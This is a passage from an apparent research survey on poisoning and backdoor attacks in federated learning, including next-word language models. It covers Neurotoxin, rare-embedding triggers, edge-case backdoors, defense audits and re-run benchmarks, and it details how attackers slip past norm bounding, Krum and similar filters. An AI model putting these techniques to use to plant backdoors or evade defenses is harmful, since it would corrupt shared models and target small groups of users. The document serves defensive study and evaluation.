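| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 30 | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional Cretan costume | A randomly chosen class |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
| Reddit next word | 80,000 | 100 or 10 | "People in Athens are" | "rude" |

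The paper's main text gives 100 clients per round for the Reddit task, but its appendix gives 10.

The attacker mixes rare examples with ordinary ones. The attacks worked well when more than half of the examples were rare. Including some ordinary examples kept the update shorter and so harder to filter out.

In the data-poisoning version, the genuine training software runs on this mixture. The other two versions require the attacker to control the software. One uses projected gradient descent, which keeps the attacker's model within a distance δ of the shared model during training. The other does the same but also magnifies the update, as Sun and colleagues' bounded attack did.

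### Results against defenses

The main tests of defenses used photographs, digits and tweets, with one attacker in every tenth round. Norm bounding used a threshold of 2 for the images and 1.5 for the tweets. Both versions of the attack that forged model updates planted the backdoor under every defense tested. Data poisoning also got past norm bounding, but more slowly.

Krum and Multi-Krum stopped data poisoning on the photographs, because training on the mixture produced unusually long updates. But Krum strengthened the attacks that used forged updates, because it keeps only one update per round, and a forged update that it selects replaces the whole average. The attacker adjusted δ to get past each defense, which assumes knowledge of the server's settings that someone controlling an ordinary phone would not have.

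*Attack of the Tails* concludes that an attacker needs to control 0.5 to 1 percent of clients. It also tested random client selection with 0.5 to 5 percent of clients malicious, and fixed schedules with as few as one attack in 100 rounds. With fewer attacks, the backdoor took longer to appear but still did if training continued long enough. The paper describes no defense for these runs.

### Can anyone rule out or find such a backdoor?

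*Attack of the Tails* also proves that backdoors are at least as hard to prevent as adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. The proof changes one layer of a network, replacing its weight matrix W with W′. Let x be the signal that an input sends into this layer. If the input is ordinary, the new layer must behave as before:

W′x = Wx

If the input is one of the attacker's rare ones, let x̃ be the signal from its adversarially altered copy. The new layer must treat the original as the old layer treated the copy:

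W′x = Wx̃

The later layers then make the attacker's error on an input that nobody has altered. These are linear equations, and the smallest change that solves them satisfies

‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε · √k / ρ

where ε is the largest alteration needed to fool the original network, k is the number of rare inputs, and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of signals. ρ is close to zero when the signal from one input is nearly a combination of the others. If small alterations fool a model, a small change to its parameters can therefore hold a backdoor. Conversely, a model immune to such backdoors would also be immune to adversarial examples, and the paper calls achieving that a major open problem.

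The theorem covers fully connected networks and requires the signals from all the examples to be linearly independent. That is possible only if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are examples. The last layers of the paper's CIFAR-10 network have 512 inputs, far fewer than the dataset's 50,000 training images. The theorem also shows only that a backdoored model exists nearby, not that a few clipped updates among thousands of honest ones could reach it.

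Two further results concern detection. The first is that checking whether a network ever gives a wrong answer is NP-hard when the defender knows the correct answer for every input. No known method solves this problem efficiently in every case, though particular networks may still be easy to check.

The second result assumes that inputs are spread evenly over all lists of n numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose one network always outputs 0 and another outputs a positive number only when the average of the n numbers exceeds three-quarters. The share of inputs above that threshold is at most e^(−n/8), which is less than 10⁻¹⁶⁶ for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 numbers. The paper's proof sketch sets the threshold at one half, but half of all inputs exceed that, so the argument needs a higher one. Random tests would almost never find the difference between the networks, and neither would a gradient-based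 search, because the gradient is zero everywhere below the threshold. Real photographs and sentences are not spread evenly, so a defender who knows which inputs matter can do better.

These results weaken the case for relying on an inspection before release. They are less relevant to norm bounding, which limits an attacker without having to find the backdoor.

### Hiding a backdoor where honest training rarely reaches

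Most backdoors fade once the attacker stops sending updates, because later honest training overwrites them. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) slowed this by having the attacker avoid changing the few percent of the shared model's parameters that changed most in the previous round.

Suppose a model has four parameters, which changed by 0.9, 0.02, −0.7 and 0.01 in the last round. Honest clients are mainly training the first and third. If the backdoor needs changes of 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.25, the attacker sends 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.25 and keeps training only the second and fourth parameters. In practice, avoiding 1 to 5 percent of the parameters worked best. When the attacker avoided 25 percent or more, too little capacity remained for the backdoor and most of the benefit disappeared.

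Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's durability by its lifespan, the number of rounds its accuracy stays above a set level, usually 50 percent, after the attacker's last update. In every experiment, the server clipped updates at the tightest threshold that did not harm ordinary training.

| Task and backdoor | Malicious updates | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
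| Reddit, insult to a nationality | 40 | 11 | 67 |
| Reddit, insult to a skin colour | 40 | 17 | 70 |
| Reddit, complaint about a place's roads | 40 | 18 | 54 |
| Reddit, complaint about a place's roads | 100 | 159 | 173 |
| Reddit, insult triggered by a single word | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| Reddit, 100 clients per round | 150 | 56 | 154 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary images | 250 | 116 | 279 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary images | 200 | 943 | 1,723 |

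The paper summarizes the result as a doubling of backdoor lifespans, but the gain ranged from almost nothing to sixfold. It was largest for backdoors on common phrases, which honest training otherwise erases within a few rounds. It was small for GPT-2, a language model with 120 million parameters, where the ordinary backdoor was already hard to remove. *Attack of the Tails* also found larger networks easier to backdoor, so the problem may grow if companies use federated learning to train bigger models.

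In one case, weak random noise shortened the lifespan of a Neurotoxin backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, but shortened that of the ordinary attack only from 17 to 13. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise has more effect on parameters that honest training seldom changes.

A lifespan of 70 rounds is still short compared with Gboard's published training runs of 530 to 5,000 rounds. If a keyboard backdoor faded that fast, the attacker would have to be active near the end of training for the backdoor to reach the released model. Neurotoxin also requires two consecutive versions of the model, which an attacker has only if the server selects compromised clients in both rounds.

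### Rare words

A language model represents each word by a list of numbers called its embedding. Honest clients whose text lacks a word barely change that word's embedding. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* therefore confines the backdoor to the embeddings of rare fragments such as "cf" and "mn". The attacker trains these embeddings until the model gives the attacker's chosen label to any text containing the fragments. To keep the backdoor working as the rest of the model changes, the attacker trains the embeddings against several versions of the model at once, including versions received in earlier rounds.

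With M at 1 percent, the backdoor's final accuracy in sorting news posts was 87 to 98 percent, depending on how unevenly the clients' data was divided. Accuracy on ordinary text did not fall. The tightest norm bound that preserved ordinary accuracy disrupted the backdoor during training but hardly lowered its final accuracy, because an update with a small norm is enough to change a few embeddings. A data-poisoning version of the attack did worse under the same bound.

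Taking the median of each parameter across clients stopped the attack, because most clients send a change close to zero for a rare word, which keeps the median close to zero. But combining updates this way took four to five times as long. Multi-Krum also worked as long as fewer than 10 percent of clients were malicious, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by about 7 points.

The attack needed a much smaller share of clients on an easier task, classifying sentences as positive or negative. At M = 0.1 percent, the backdoor's accuracy exceeded 90 percent without norm bounding. Because 0.1 percent of the simulation's 100 clients is only a tenth of a client, the experiment represented it with one attack every 100 rounds, or about two malicious updates in a 200-round run. The paper acknowledges that real attackers may control a far smaller share of clients.

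### Triggers that look natural

An attacker can also keep the update small by designing a trigger that the model can learn with little change. *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a generator that adds a faint pattern to each image, so that the network's internal response to the image resembles its response to the attacker's target class. The attacker retrains the generator as the shared model changes.

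Their server set the clipping threshold in each round to the average length of the updates, excluding the longest and shortest. This weakened earlier attacks on three of four datasets but had less effect on FTA. On FEMNIST it failed against every attack they compared. Honest updates there were already long, about 1.2 in the tenth round compared with 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST, so a threshold that fitted them was too high to stop the backdoor.

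FTA's results may overstate the effect of poisoning, because some of its generated patterns, like those of IBA, may fool even an unpoisoned model. The attacker must also be able to add the pattern to an image when the model is in use.

*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) uses triggers that could occur in an ordinary photograph. One backdoor makes a model classify a person's hair as black if the person wears sunglasses. Another makes it misread a stop sign with a small blue hat above it. Malicious clients train on matched pairs of images, with and without the trigger, while a penalty keeps their updates close to the shared model. On traffic signs, the backdoor succeeded at least 98 percent of the time when the server used the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum. The triggers are realistic, but the attacker controlled two of the eight clients, and all eight took part in every round.

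### Which attacks work at 0.01 to 0.1 percent?

Every attack in the table succeeded in its own test. If a paper used a fixed schedule, M is the attacker's share of updates.

| Attack | N | n | When attackers take part | M, stated or implied | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-case, photographs | 200 | 10 | Fixed, 1 round in 10 | 1% | Norm bounding |
| Edge-case, tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Fixed, 1 round in 10 | 1% | Norm bounding |
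| Edge-case, digits | 3,383 | 30 | Fixed, 1 round in 10 | 0.33% | Norm bounding |
| Edge-case, random selection | 200 or more | 10 or more | Random | 0.5 to 5% | None described |
| Edge-case, rarest schedule | 200 or more | 10 or more | Fixed, 1 round in 100 | 0.1% or less | None described |
| Neurotoxin, Reddit | 8,000 | 10 | Fixed, 40 rounds in a row | 10% during the attack, 0.2% of the run | Norm bounding |
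| Neurotoxin, larger rounds | 8,000 | 100 | Fixed, 150 rounds in a row | 1% during the attack, 0.05% of the run | Norm bounding |
| Rare words, news | 100 | 10 | Random | 1% | Norm bounding |
| Rare words, sentiment | 100 | 10 | Fixed, 1 round in 100 | 0.1% | None |
| FTA | Not in main text | 10 | Fixed | 10% in attacked rounds | Norm bounding |
| Sunglasses and hat | 8 | 8 | Every round | 25% | Robust aggregation |
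| Attacker who sees all updates | 20 | 20 (implied) | Every round | 5% | Norm bounding |

No experiment combines norm bounding, random selection and M at or below 0.1 percent. The edge-case and rare-word tests that reached 0.1 percent did not use norm bounding. Neurotoxin reached 0.05 percent with norm bounding, but only as an average over the whole run. Zhang and colleagues describe their attackers as in line with earlier work, including that of Shejwalkar and colleagues, but those attackers took part in 150 rounds in a row. If 100 clients were selected at random per round at M = 0.05 percent, an attacker would take part in only about 5 percent of rounds.

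The formula for an attacker's influence gives a rough idea of what would happen at lower rates. With a clipping threshold τ and a server step size of 1, those 150 Neurotoxin updates could move the model by at most 150 × τ/100 = 1.5τ. At M = 0.01 percent, forgers could move it by an expected 0.3τ over 3,000 rounds. That is a fifth of the influence, spread over 20 times as many rounds, and honest training would counteract it throughout, so a backdoor on a common phrase would probably not survive.

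Backdoors triggered by rare words are harder to dismiss, because honest clients do not undo the attacker's earlier changes. In the news task, M was 1 percent and training lasted 50 rounds. With the same server settings, the attacker would have the same total influence after 500 rounds if M were 0.1 percent, and after 5,000 rounds, the length of Gboard's longest published run, if M were 0.01 percent. Including more clients in each round would not change this total. The noise that Gboard adds for privacy might drown out such a slow change, but the noise in the rare-word and Neurotoxin tests was too weak to show whether it would.

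The limit for data poisoners is higher, at 0.1 percent, and the edge-case attack also works through poisoned data. An experiment with norm bounding, random selection and thousands of clients per round would test the sceptics' position on backdoors more directly than any experiment in the table.

Operators could also add a second defense, such as the brief training on clean data that Fenaux and colleagues recommend. Norm bounding followed by clean training still failed once 4 of 20 clients were malicious. Clean training combined with Krum or either of two other filters withstood 8 malicious clients out of 20, and Neurotoxin succeeded less than 4 percent of the time against these combinations. However, the published attacks they compared did not include edge-case backdoors. Clean training may do little to correct the model's answer to a rare input if the clean examples contain nothing like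 it.

### Who is harmed

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied untargeted attacks instead, because these worsen the service for users in general and can go unnoticed. A backdoor triggered by one airline's planes or one director's name affects far fewer people.

*Attack of the Tails* accepts that such failures would be infrequent but warns that they would fall mainly on small groups, such as people who wear a certain ethnic dress or write in a style that is uncommon where most of the data comes from. An attacker could also target a small group by choosing a surname or a dialect word. For example, a keyboard could complete a family's name with an insult, which would harm that family even if nobody else saw it.

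Average accuracy cannot reveal this harm. If a surname appears in one of every 100,000 predictions, a backdoor that makes the model get all of those predictions wrong lowers accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points. In Zhang and colleagues' Reddit tests, accuracy on ordinary text was 16.65 percent before the attacks and about 16.4 percent afterwards, although the model was producing insults. Such a model would count as almost undamaged in the sceptics' experiments. An operator can test the model on a list of nationalities, religions and common names before release, but an attacker can pick something that is not on the list.

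Some of these backdoors would also reach many people. Neurotoxin's single-word trigger was an ordinary word for a skin colour. A rare-word trigger can work without users writing it, since an attacker could insert it into spam that a poisoned recommendation system then shows to everyone.

Stricter defenses can harm the same minorities. *Attack of the Tails* gave ten honest clients correctly labeled photographs of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. In another test, one honest client had 588 extra photographs of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected this client's updates as too unusual, and the finished model was poor at recognizing WOW's planes.

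## Audits of the literature and re-run benchmarks

Poisoning experiments are hard to compare because each paper chooses its own datasets, number of clients and attack schedule. The researchers making these choices usually also invented the attack or defense they are testing. A few studies have examined such choices across many papers or re-run other researchers' methods under common conditions. They found that some practices make attacks look too strong, while others make defenses look too good.

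### Fifty papers on defenses

*On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) classified 50 defense papers by training algorithm, datasets, attacks tested, and how they divided data among clients. A longer audit, *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), also covered 50 papers and added two criteria, the type of federated learning and the measure of success. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr worked on both audits and on the 2021 critique of the field's assumptions, so the audits are not an independent check on that critique.

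| Choice | Share of the 50 papers | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A slow training algorithm | about 40% | Attacks look stronger |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) as the only or main evidence | about 30% | Defenses look stronger |
| The same mix of data on every client | about 50% | Defenses look stronger |
| Only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | about 40% | Defenses look stronger |
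| No cross-device test | 76% | Attacks look stronger, and some unworkable defenses look usable |
| No results for individual clients | 96% | Harm to particular clients stays hidden |

FedSGD is slow because each client computes only one training step, on a small batch of its data, before sending the result. With Federated Averaging, the usual method in deployed systems, a client takes many steps before it sends its result, so the model learns in fewer rounds and an attacker has less time.

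The choice of training algorithm can greatly change how much damage an attack does. The paper that introduced the FedRecover defense trained a digit classifier with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds and reported that an attack by Fang and colleagues cut accuracy under the trimmed mean from 96 to 81 percent. Khan and colleagues switched to Federated Averaging and reached 98.7 percent in 50 rounds. The attack lowered that only to 96.7 percent, so the better algorithm had removed most of the damage that FedRecover was meant to repair.

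The result also depends on the task. With the same attack, 20 percent malicious clients and the trimmed mean as the defense, accuracy fell from 82 to 65 percent on FEMNIST and from 82 to 50 percent on CIFAR10. A researcher who tested only on MNIST would conclude that the trimmed mean works.

The way researchers divide a dataset among simulated clients also affects how robust a defense looks. One popular method, from Fang and colleagues, sorts clients into groups, gives everyone in a group the same mix of classes, and gives all clients almost the same number of examples. Honest updates within a group then resemble each other, which makes a malicious one easier to spot. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the trimmed mean looked more robust with this method than with a Dirichlet split, which randomly gives each client its own mix of classes and leaves some clients with far more data than others.

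They also report that over 95 percent of the papers ignored the strongest known attacks. That criticism is partly unfair, because one of the two attacks they name dates from 2021 and about 20 of the 50 papers are older than that.

### A defense that needs the same clients every round

FedRecover combines several of these habits. The method is meant to repair a model after the operator has identified the malicious clients. The server keeps every update from the original training and then repeats the training without those clients. It estimates the honest clients' new updates from the stored ones, which spares them most of the work. It requests real updates only in the opening rounds, periodically after that, in the last few rounds, and when an estimate looks abnormal.

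Khan and colleagues could not obtain the original code, so they wrote their own version and confirmed that it matched the published results on MNIST. On that dataset, their version raised a poisoned model's accuracy from 80 to 91 percent, close to the 92 percent that honest clients could achieve alone. On FEMNIST and CIFAR10, the repaired models were 11 and 19 points less accurate than what honest clients could achieve alone.

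Requesting real updates more often helped FedRecover but removed the reason for using it. FedRecover reached 81 percent on FEMNIST when the server requested real updates in about 85 of 200 rounds, but ordinary training from scratch reaches the same level in 85 rounds.

FedRecover also works well only if the operator can identify the malicious clients. When the simulated detector missed half of the malicious clients and wrongly flagged half of the honest ones, FedRecover raised accuracy only from 57 to 59 percent, compared with 82 percent for a clean model. Even when both error rates were 10 percent, accuracy reached only 74 percent.

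A keyboard company could not use FedRecover, because it would have too few updates from each client to predict the next one. A server that picks 10 of 1,000 clients per round for 1,000 rounds collects about ten updates from each client, roughly 100 rounds apart. FLDetector, a defense that flags clients whose updates stray from a prediction based on their earlier ones, has the same problem.

The 2025 audit includes a test that is much more like a keyboard application. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, with 50 users per round for 1,500 rounds. They report that the attack had no effect, even under plain averaging. This is the largest population in the audits' tests of untargeted poisoning, and the result supports the sceptics. But the two attacks the paper describes adjust forged updates to evade robust rules, so the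 result probably does not extend to an attacker who sends an enormous forged update.

Most of the other re-runs kept 20 percent of clients malicious. In 2023, Khan and colleagues called that share unreasonable in practice but used it to keep their results comparable with earlier work. The losses of 17 and 32 points under the trimmed mean therefore show that the rule can fail under a heavy attack, but they are weak evidence of what a deployed system would lose. Khan and colleagues also limited the sceptics' claim to very large applications like Gboard and Siri. In their view, attackers can effectively poison the small and medium-sized systems that developers build with standard libraries, for example by tampering with network traffic.

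### Six backdoors under less tidy conditions

The audits of defenses mostly concern untargeted poisoning. Chen and colleagues turned to attacks, and the results they have published so far are all for backdoors. They re-implemented six:

- Model replacement, Neurotoxin and the edge-case backdoor, which uses rare inputs.
- DBA, which splits a trigger into fragments and has each malicious client train on one of them. The attacker later shows the model the whole trigger.
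- CerP, in which malicious clients coordinate so that none of their updates looks unusual.
- A3FL, which keeps redesigning the trigger to suit the current shared model.

They ran all six on images (CIFAR10 and FEMNIST). Only the first three and DBA also worked with text and tables. The text tasks were sorting news stories by topic (AGNews) and judging film reviews (IMDB). The tables recorded hospital stays (Texas100) and shopping histories (Purchase100). Training lasted 2,000 rounds on images and 500 on the other tasks.

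The server chose 10 of 100 clients at random in each round, and between 1 and 10 percent of the clients were malicious. The server averaged updates with no defense. Chen and colleagues justify this by pointing out that few software platforms offer a robust aggregation rule.

The experiments compared an "ideal" condition with a "practical" one. In the ideal condition, every client had the same mix of data (except on FEMNIST, which kept its natural division by writer), and devices and connections were uniform. In the practical condition, data varied between clients, slower devices did less training, and the server was more likely to lose updates from clients with poor connections.

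Most papers report a backdoor's success rate after the last round, but that figure can mislead if the rate varies a lot between rounds. Chen and colleagues instead report the mean and standard deviation over the last tenth of training, or 50 rounds in a run of 500. If a backdoor works perfectly after every second round and fails completely after the others, their measure gives 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 50 points. The usual measure gives 0 or 100 percent, depending on when training stops. They measure accuracy on ordinary inputs the same way, to see whether users would notice the attack.

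Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under practical ones, the results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Result under practical conditions |
|---|---|
| Texas100 | The edge-case backdoor stayed effective, while DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin were much weaker |
| Purchase100 | DBA did well at one malicious share, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share; model replacement largely failed |
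| CIFAR10 | Several attacks still succeeded often, but with large swings between rounds |
| FEMNIST | Large swings between rounds |
| IMDB and AGNews | Several attacks still succeeded often, and the stronger ones did little harm to ordinary accuracy |

Attack success sometimes fell as the share of malicious clients rose, though chance may explain part of this. At a 1 percent share, only one client is malicious, so the result depends heavily on which client it is and what data it holds. Chen and colleagues do not report how many times they repeated each run.

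They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated the risk from poisoning. Their comparison supports a narrower claim, that an attack's success on uniform clients doesn't reliably predict its success on varied ones. They attribute the weaker results partly to random client selection and small shares of malicious clients, but they define the two conditions so that these features are the same in both and only the data, devices and connections differ.

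The practical condition is also fairly mild. They split the data with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, while other benchmarks use 0.5 or less, which makes the data more uneven. They drew each client's handicaps in computing power and connection from a bell curve centred on zero, so most clients were only slightly handicapped. Larger differences between clients might weaken the attacks further, or might help them by making honest updates more erratic.

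An unstable backdoor can still be a threat. An operator releases one model, usually without knowing that it contains a backdoor. If the backdoor works after half of the final rounds, there is about an even chance that it works in the released model. An attacker who only needs to succeed once may accept those odds. The collapse in accuracy on Purchase100 protects better than instability does, because an operator would probably notice the collapse and not release the model.

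Model replacement may have performed poorly because it relies on magnified updates, which Chen and colleagues exclude from their practical threat model since magnification damages ordinary accuracy. They have not published the scaling factors, triggers or proportions of poisoned data for each attack, so outsiders cannot yet check how much of the original attack remained in the test. Their software also includes untargeted attacks, but this version of the paper omits those results.

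### Errors in the attackers' code

Dao and colleagues built their benchmark, BackFed, partly because they distrusted published code. Their review of the official software for several attacks found errors that affected the reported results:

- Most of the attacks add the trigger to an image after normalisation, the step that rescales pixel values for the network. Someone attacking a real system can change only the original image.
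- The code for A3FL lets triggered inputs take values from −2 to 2, although valid inputs should lie between 0 and 1. The attack became much less effective once they fixed this.
- The code for an attack called 3DFed miscalculates distances inside DeepSight, a defense it is supposed to beat. This makes DeepSight much worse at recognising malicious updates.
- Neurotoxin uses the same examples to plant the backdoor and to measure it. Its score can therefore include examples that the model has merely memorised.

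The last error is a reason for some caution about Neurotoxin's published success rates and lifespans. Dao and colleagues do not say how much each mistake changed the results, and a flawed attack may still be effective. In their tests, which presumably used the corrected code, A3FL still succeeded 96.9 percent of the time on CIFAR10 under plain averaging.

### Which attacks and defenses held up?

BackFed's standard attacker controls 10 percent of clients, and the server selects clients at random. Malicious clients can share triggers and updates with each other but do not see honest clients' updates or know the server's rule. The attack starts after the model has finished learning and lasts 300 rounds. Each malicious client poisons 20 of the 64 examples in every batch. BackFed then runs another 300 rounds without attacks to measure how long the backdoor lasts.

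These rules weakened DBA the most. Under plain averaging it succeeded 37.8 percent of the time on CIFAR10, compared with 58.2 percent for a simple fixed pattern with the same number of pixels. On FEMNIST the figures were 0.2 and 65.2 percent. The paper that introduced DBA had found the opposite, but it assumed that the server always selects all the malicious clients together. Under random selection, the fragments of the trigger arrive in different rounds. When Dao and colleagues restored the original assumption, DBA became stronger and lasted longer.

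Attacks designed to last, such as Neurotoxin, worked better when all malicious clients trained on the same data, which is another assumption that papers rarely mention. With different data, each client picked different parameters to hide the backdoor in, and together they covered more of the parameters that honest training changes. An attacker who controls the software on every compromised phone could send them all one dataset, but this would be harder for an attacker who can only poison data.

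The defenses did not do well either. The first four columns of figures show the backdoor's average success over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and the last column shows ordinary accuracy on FEMNIST when there is no attack.

| Server's rule | CIFAR10, fixed pattern | CIFAR10, edge-case | FEMNIST, fixed pattern | FEMNIST, edge-case | FEMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 46.6% | 65.2% | 91.6% | 74.8% |
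| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 46.8% | 66.9% | 93.8% | 73.3% |
| Median | 59.5% | 50.7% | 26.4% | 88.5% | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 85.6% | 93.0% | 70.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 0.2% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| Robust Learning Rate | 11.3% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 27.9% |

Every backdoor in the table was more successful under the trimmed mean than under plain averaging. Each poisoned update differs only slightly from an honest one, so the trimmed mean probably discarded more honest outliers than malicious values. Krum stopped the fixed-pattern backdoor but did nothing against the edge-case backdoor on FEMNIST. It also failed on CIFAR10 when the malicious clients magnified their updates and all attacked in the same round, because their updates were then close to each other.

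Robust Learning Rate, which reverses the server's update to a parameter when too few clients agree on the update's direction, has the lowest attack success rates overall. But the FEMNIST model trained with it was only 27.9 percent accurate, which no operator would accept.

Defenses that try to detect malicious updates were just as inconsistent. Multi-Krum caught 83 percent of the malicious updates that carried the fixed pattern on CIFAR10 but only 26 percent on FEMNIST, even though the server was given the number to look for. The BackdoorIndicator filter flagged 99.1 percent of honest updates as malicious on FEMNIST in rounds without any attacker.

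The server's step size was 0.1 in all of these tests. Dao and colleagues found that a small step makes a backdoor slower to plant but slower to fade, and they recommend values of 0.4 to 0.6. The backdoor lifespans they measured against each defense may therefore be longer than they would be in a system that follows their advice.

Time also limits attackers. Dao and colleagues report in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 that most backdoor attacks need so much extra training that they could miss a server's deadline and be excluded. An attacker could avoid some of that work by preparing a fixed trigger in advance.

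### How far the re-runs agree

Chen et al. and Dao et al. used separate software, and both found that an attack's success varies widely between datasets and that DBA is unreliable under random selection. The DBA result is especially firm because neither team had proposed that attack. Their criticism of the wider literature is less independent. For example, Chen et al. take the figure of 40 percent for slow training algorithms from the 2023 audit, so both papers report the same measurement.

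Results for model replacement seem to conflict. The attack largely failed on Purchase100 but succeeded more than 95 percent of the time in BackFed's tests on Reddit posts and tweets, and its success rate stayed that high for 200 rounds after the attack stopped. BackFed let attackers magnify their updates, which probably explains the success. In those tests, the server had no defense and 10 percent of clients were malicious. On CIFAR10 and FEMNIST, norm clipping stopped the same kind of attack almost completely.

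The two teams also use "practical" to describe shares of malicious clients that exceed the limits in Shejwalkar and colleagues' 2021 critique. A range of 1 to 10 percent is 10 to 100 times the critique's limit for data poisoning and 100 to 1,000 times its limit for forged updates. Chen and colleagues defend their range by citing the cost of compromising devices, but they give no cost estimate that supports 1 percent rather than 0.01 percent.

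With only 100 clients, they could not have gone lower than 1 percent. Small populations restrict most of these studies in the same way:

| Experiment | N | n | Malicious clients in the test | Malicious clients at M = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, FEMNIST | 300 | 300 | 60 | 0.03 |
| Chen and colleagues, all tasks | 100 | 10 | 1 to 10 | 0.01 |
| BackFed, CIFAR10 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
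| BackFed, FEMNIST | 3,550 | 30 | 355 | 0.4 |
| BackFed, Reddit | 83,293 | 100 | about 8,300 | 8 |
| BackFed, tweets | 660,120 | 50 | about 66,000 | 66 |

Computing time is one reason for the small numbers. Heyi Zhang and colleagues released the benchmark FLPoison in February 2025. According to Dao and colleagues, it simulates clients one after another. BackFed trains several clients at once and is more than seven times as fast when a CIFAR10 round includes 100 clients. A round of 6,500 clients, as in Gboard, would still take a long time to simulate.

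The last two rows show that researchers can test the 2021 ceilings with an existing dataset. In BackFed's attack on the tweet classifier, the server received 10,000 updates over 200 rounds, about 1,000 of them from malicious clients. At M = 0.01 percent, the expected number would have been one. The average user in that dataset wrote fewer than three tweets, so the dataset is a crude substitute for keyboard data. But the same software could run the attack with 66 malicious clients instead of 66,000, for several thousand rounds and with norm clipping on.

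## Consortia of organisations and the insider threat

Many poisoning experiments give the attacker 10 or 20 percent of clients, which in a large keyboard system would mean millions of phones. In cross-silo federated learning, one dishonest member can make up that share. If five organisations train a model together, each is 20 percent of the clients. Even with 100 members, each is 1 percent, which is a hundred times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for forged updates from phones. Random selection offers no protection, because every member usually takes part in every round. An attacker inside one member can also choose when to attack.

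Poisoning can be argued to be unlikely on phones because nobody can control enough of them, but the same argument for a consortium has to assume that nobody will misuse even one member.

### One bad hospital among five

Suppose five hospitals train a model with a single parameter, and each honest hospital sends an update of 1.0. Under plain averaging, a malicious fifth hospital can move the parameter by −10 if it sends −54:

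(4 × 1.0 − 54)/5 = −10

With norm bounding at a threshold of 1.5, the forged update shrinks to −1.5:

(4 × 1.0 − 1.5)/5 = 0.5

The model still improves, at half the speed it would with five honest hospitals. Late in training, honest updates are smaller. If they have fallen to 0.1 and the threshold is still 1.5, the average becomes

(4 × 0.1 − 1.5)/5 = −0.22

and the model gets worse. Four honest hospitals cannot outweigh the fifth once their average update is less than a quarter of the threshold. The server can lower the threshold τ as training proceeds, but the malicious hospital can still contribute up to 0.2τ in every round. Forgers who control 0.01 percent of phones can expect to contribute at most 0.0001τ.

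The table shows how weighting hospitals by data size changes the result when honest updates are 1.0, the threshold is 1.5 and the five hospitals actually have 10,000 patients in total.

| Malicious hospital | Its weight | Average update |
|---|---|---|
| One of five equal hospitals | 20% | 0.5 |
| A small hospital with 1,000 patients | 10% | 0.75 |
| A large hospital with 6,000 patients | 60% | −0.5 |
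| A small hospital with 1,000 patients that reports 50,000 | 85% | −1.1 |

The hospitals could prevent the false report by agreeing on weights before training. A large member that turns malicious would be harder to deal with, since its weight is legitimate.

Robust aggregation is also limited when a consortium has few members. Krum's guarantee needs at least five hospitals to cover one malicious one. An honest hospital with unusual patients may also send an unusual update, and in a group of five, a rule that discards it loses a fifth of the updates.

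### Why Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the risk low

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that to forge a bank's or hospital's updates, an attacker has to break into a large organisation with professionally maintained software and stay there, since the strongest attacks adapt over many rounds. Members that collude risk breaching their contracts, and one that hacks another risks criminal liability. They consider well-known data breaches a poor comparison because the intruders steal information quickly and do not change the victim's infrastructure. They conclude that forged updates are impractical in cross-silo systems.

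Some researchers who design attacks partly agree. Xie and colleagues concede that verified institutions are harder to compromise or fake than phones, and they leave a realistic account of cross-silo attackers to future work. The survey *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) also treats poisoning as a smaller problem in cross-silo settings, but this opinion relies on other researchers' experiments and adds no new evidence.

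Under plain averaging, one enormous update is enough to poison the model, so an intruder would need to control one member's training software for only a single round. This casts doubt on the claim that an intruder must stay for a long time. Norm bounding would slow the attack, which is a good reason for a consortium to use it even if its members trust each other.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning. They simulated 50 silos, each collecting data from the same number of users, such as patients or bank customers. A small share of users were malicious, and each supplied mislabelled data, 100 times as much as the average user. The silos trained on everything they received. The attack had a negligible effect under plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread evenly across the silos or concentrated in a few.

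This is good evidence that a few dishonest customers cannot do much harm to a large consortium, but weaker evidence about a dishonest member organisation. In the paper's illustration of the concentrated attack, 50 malicious users fill one of 50 silos, which makes 2 percent of clients malicious. In a consortium of five, one such silo would be 20 percent of clients.

The result probably also depends on giving every silo equal weight. In the same illustration, the malicious silo holds as much data as 5,000 ordinary users, while the other 49 silos together hold the data of 2,450 users. Weighting by data would give the malicious silo about two-thirds of the total, unless someone noticed that it had a hundred times as much data as expected. The experiment measured overall accuracy, so it does not cover backdoors.

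### Who could corrupt a member's contribution

Contracts and liability mainly deter an organisation's leaders. Other people can corrupt its contribution without their approval, and some bad contributions are accidents.

| Source | Access to data | Access to updates | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest member | Full | Full, unless others can verify its software | Contract, liability and its own need for a good model |
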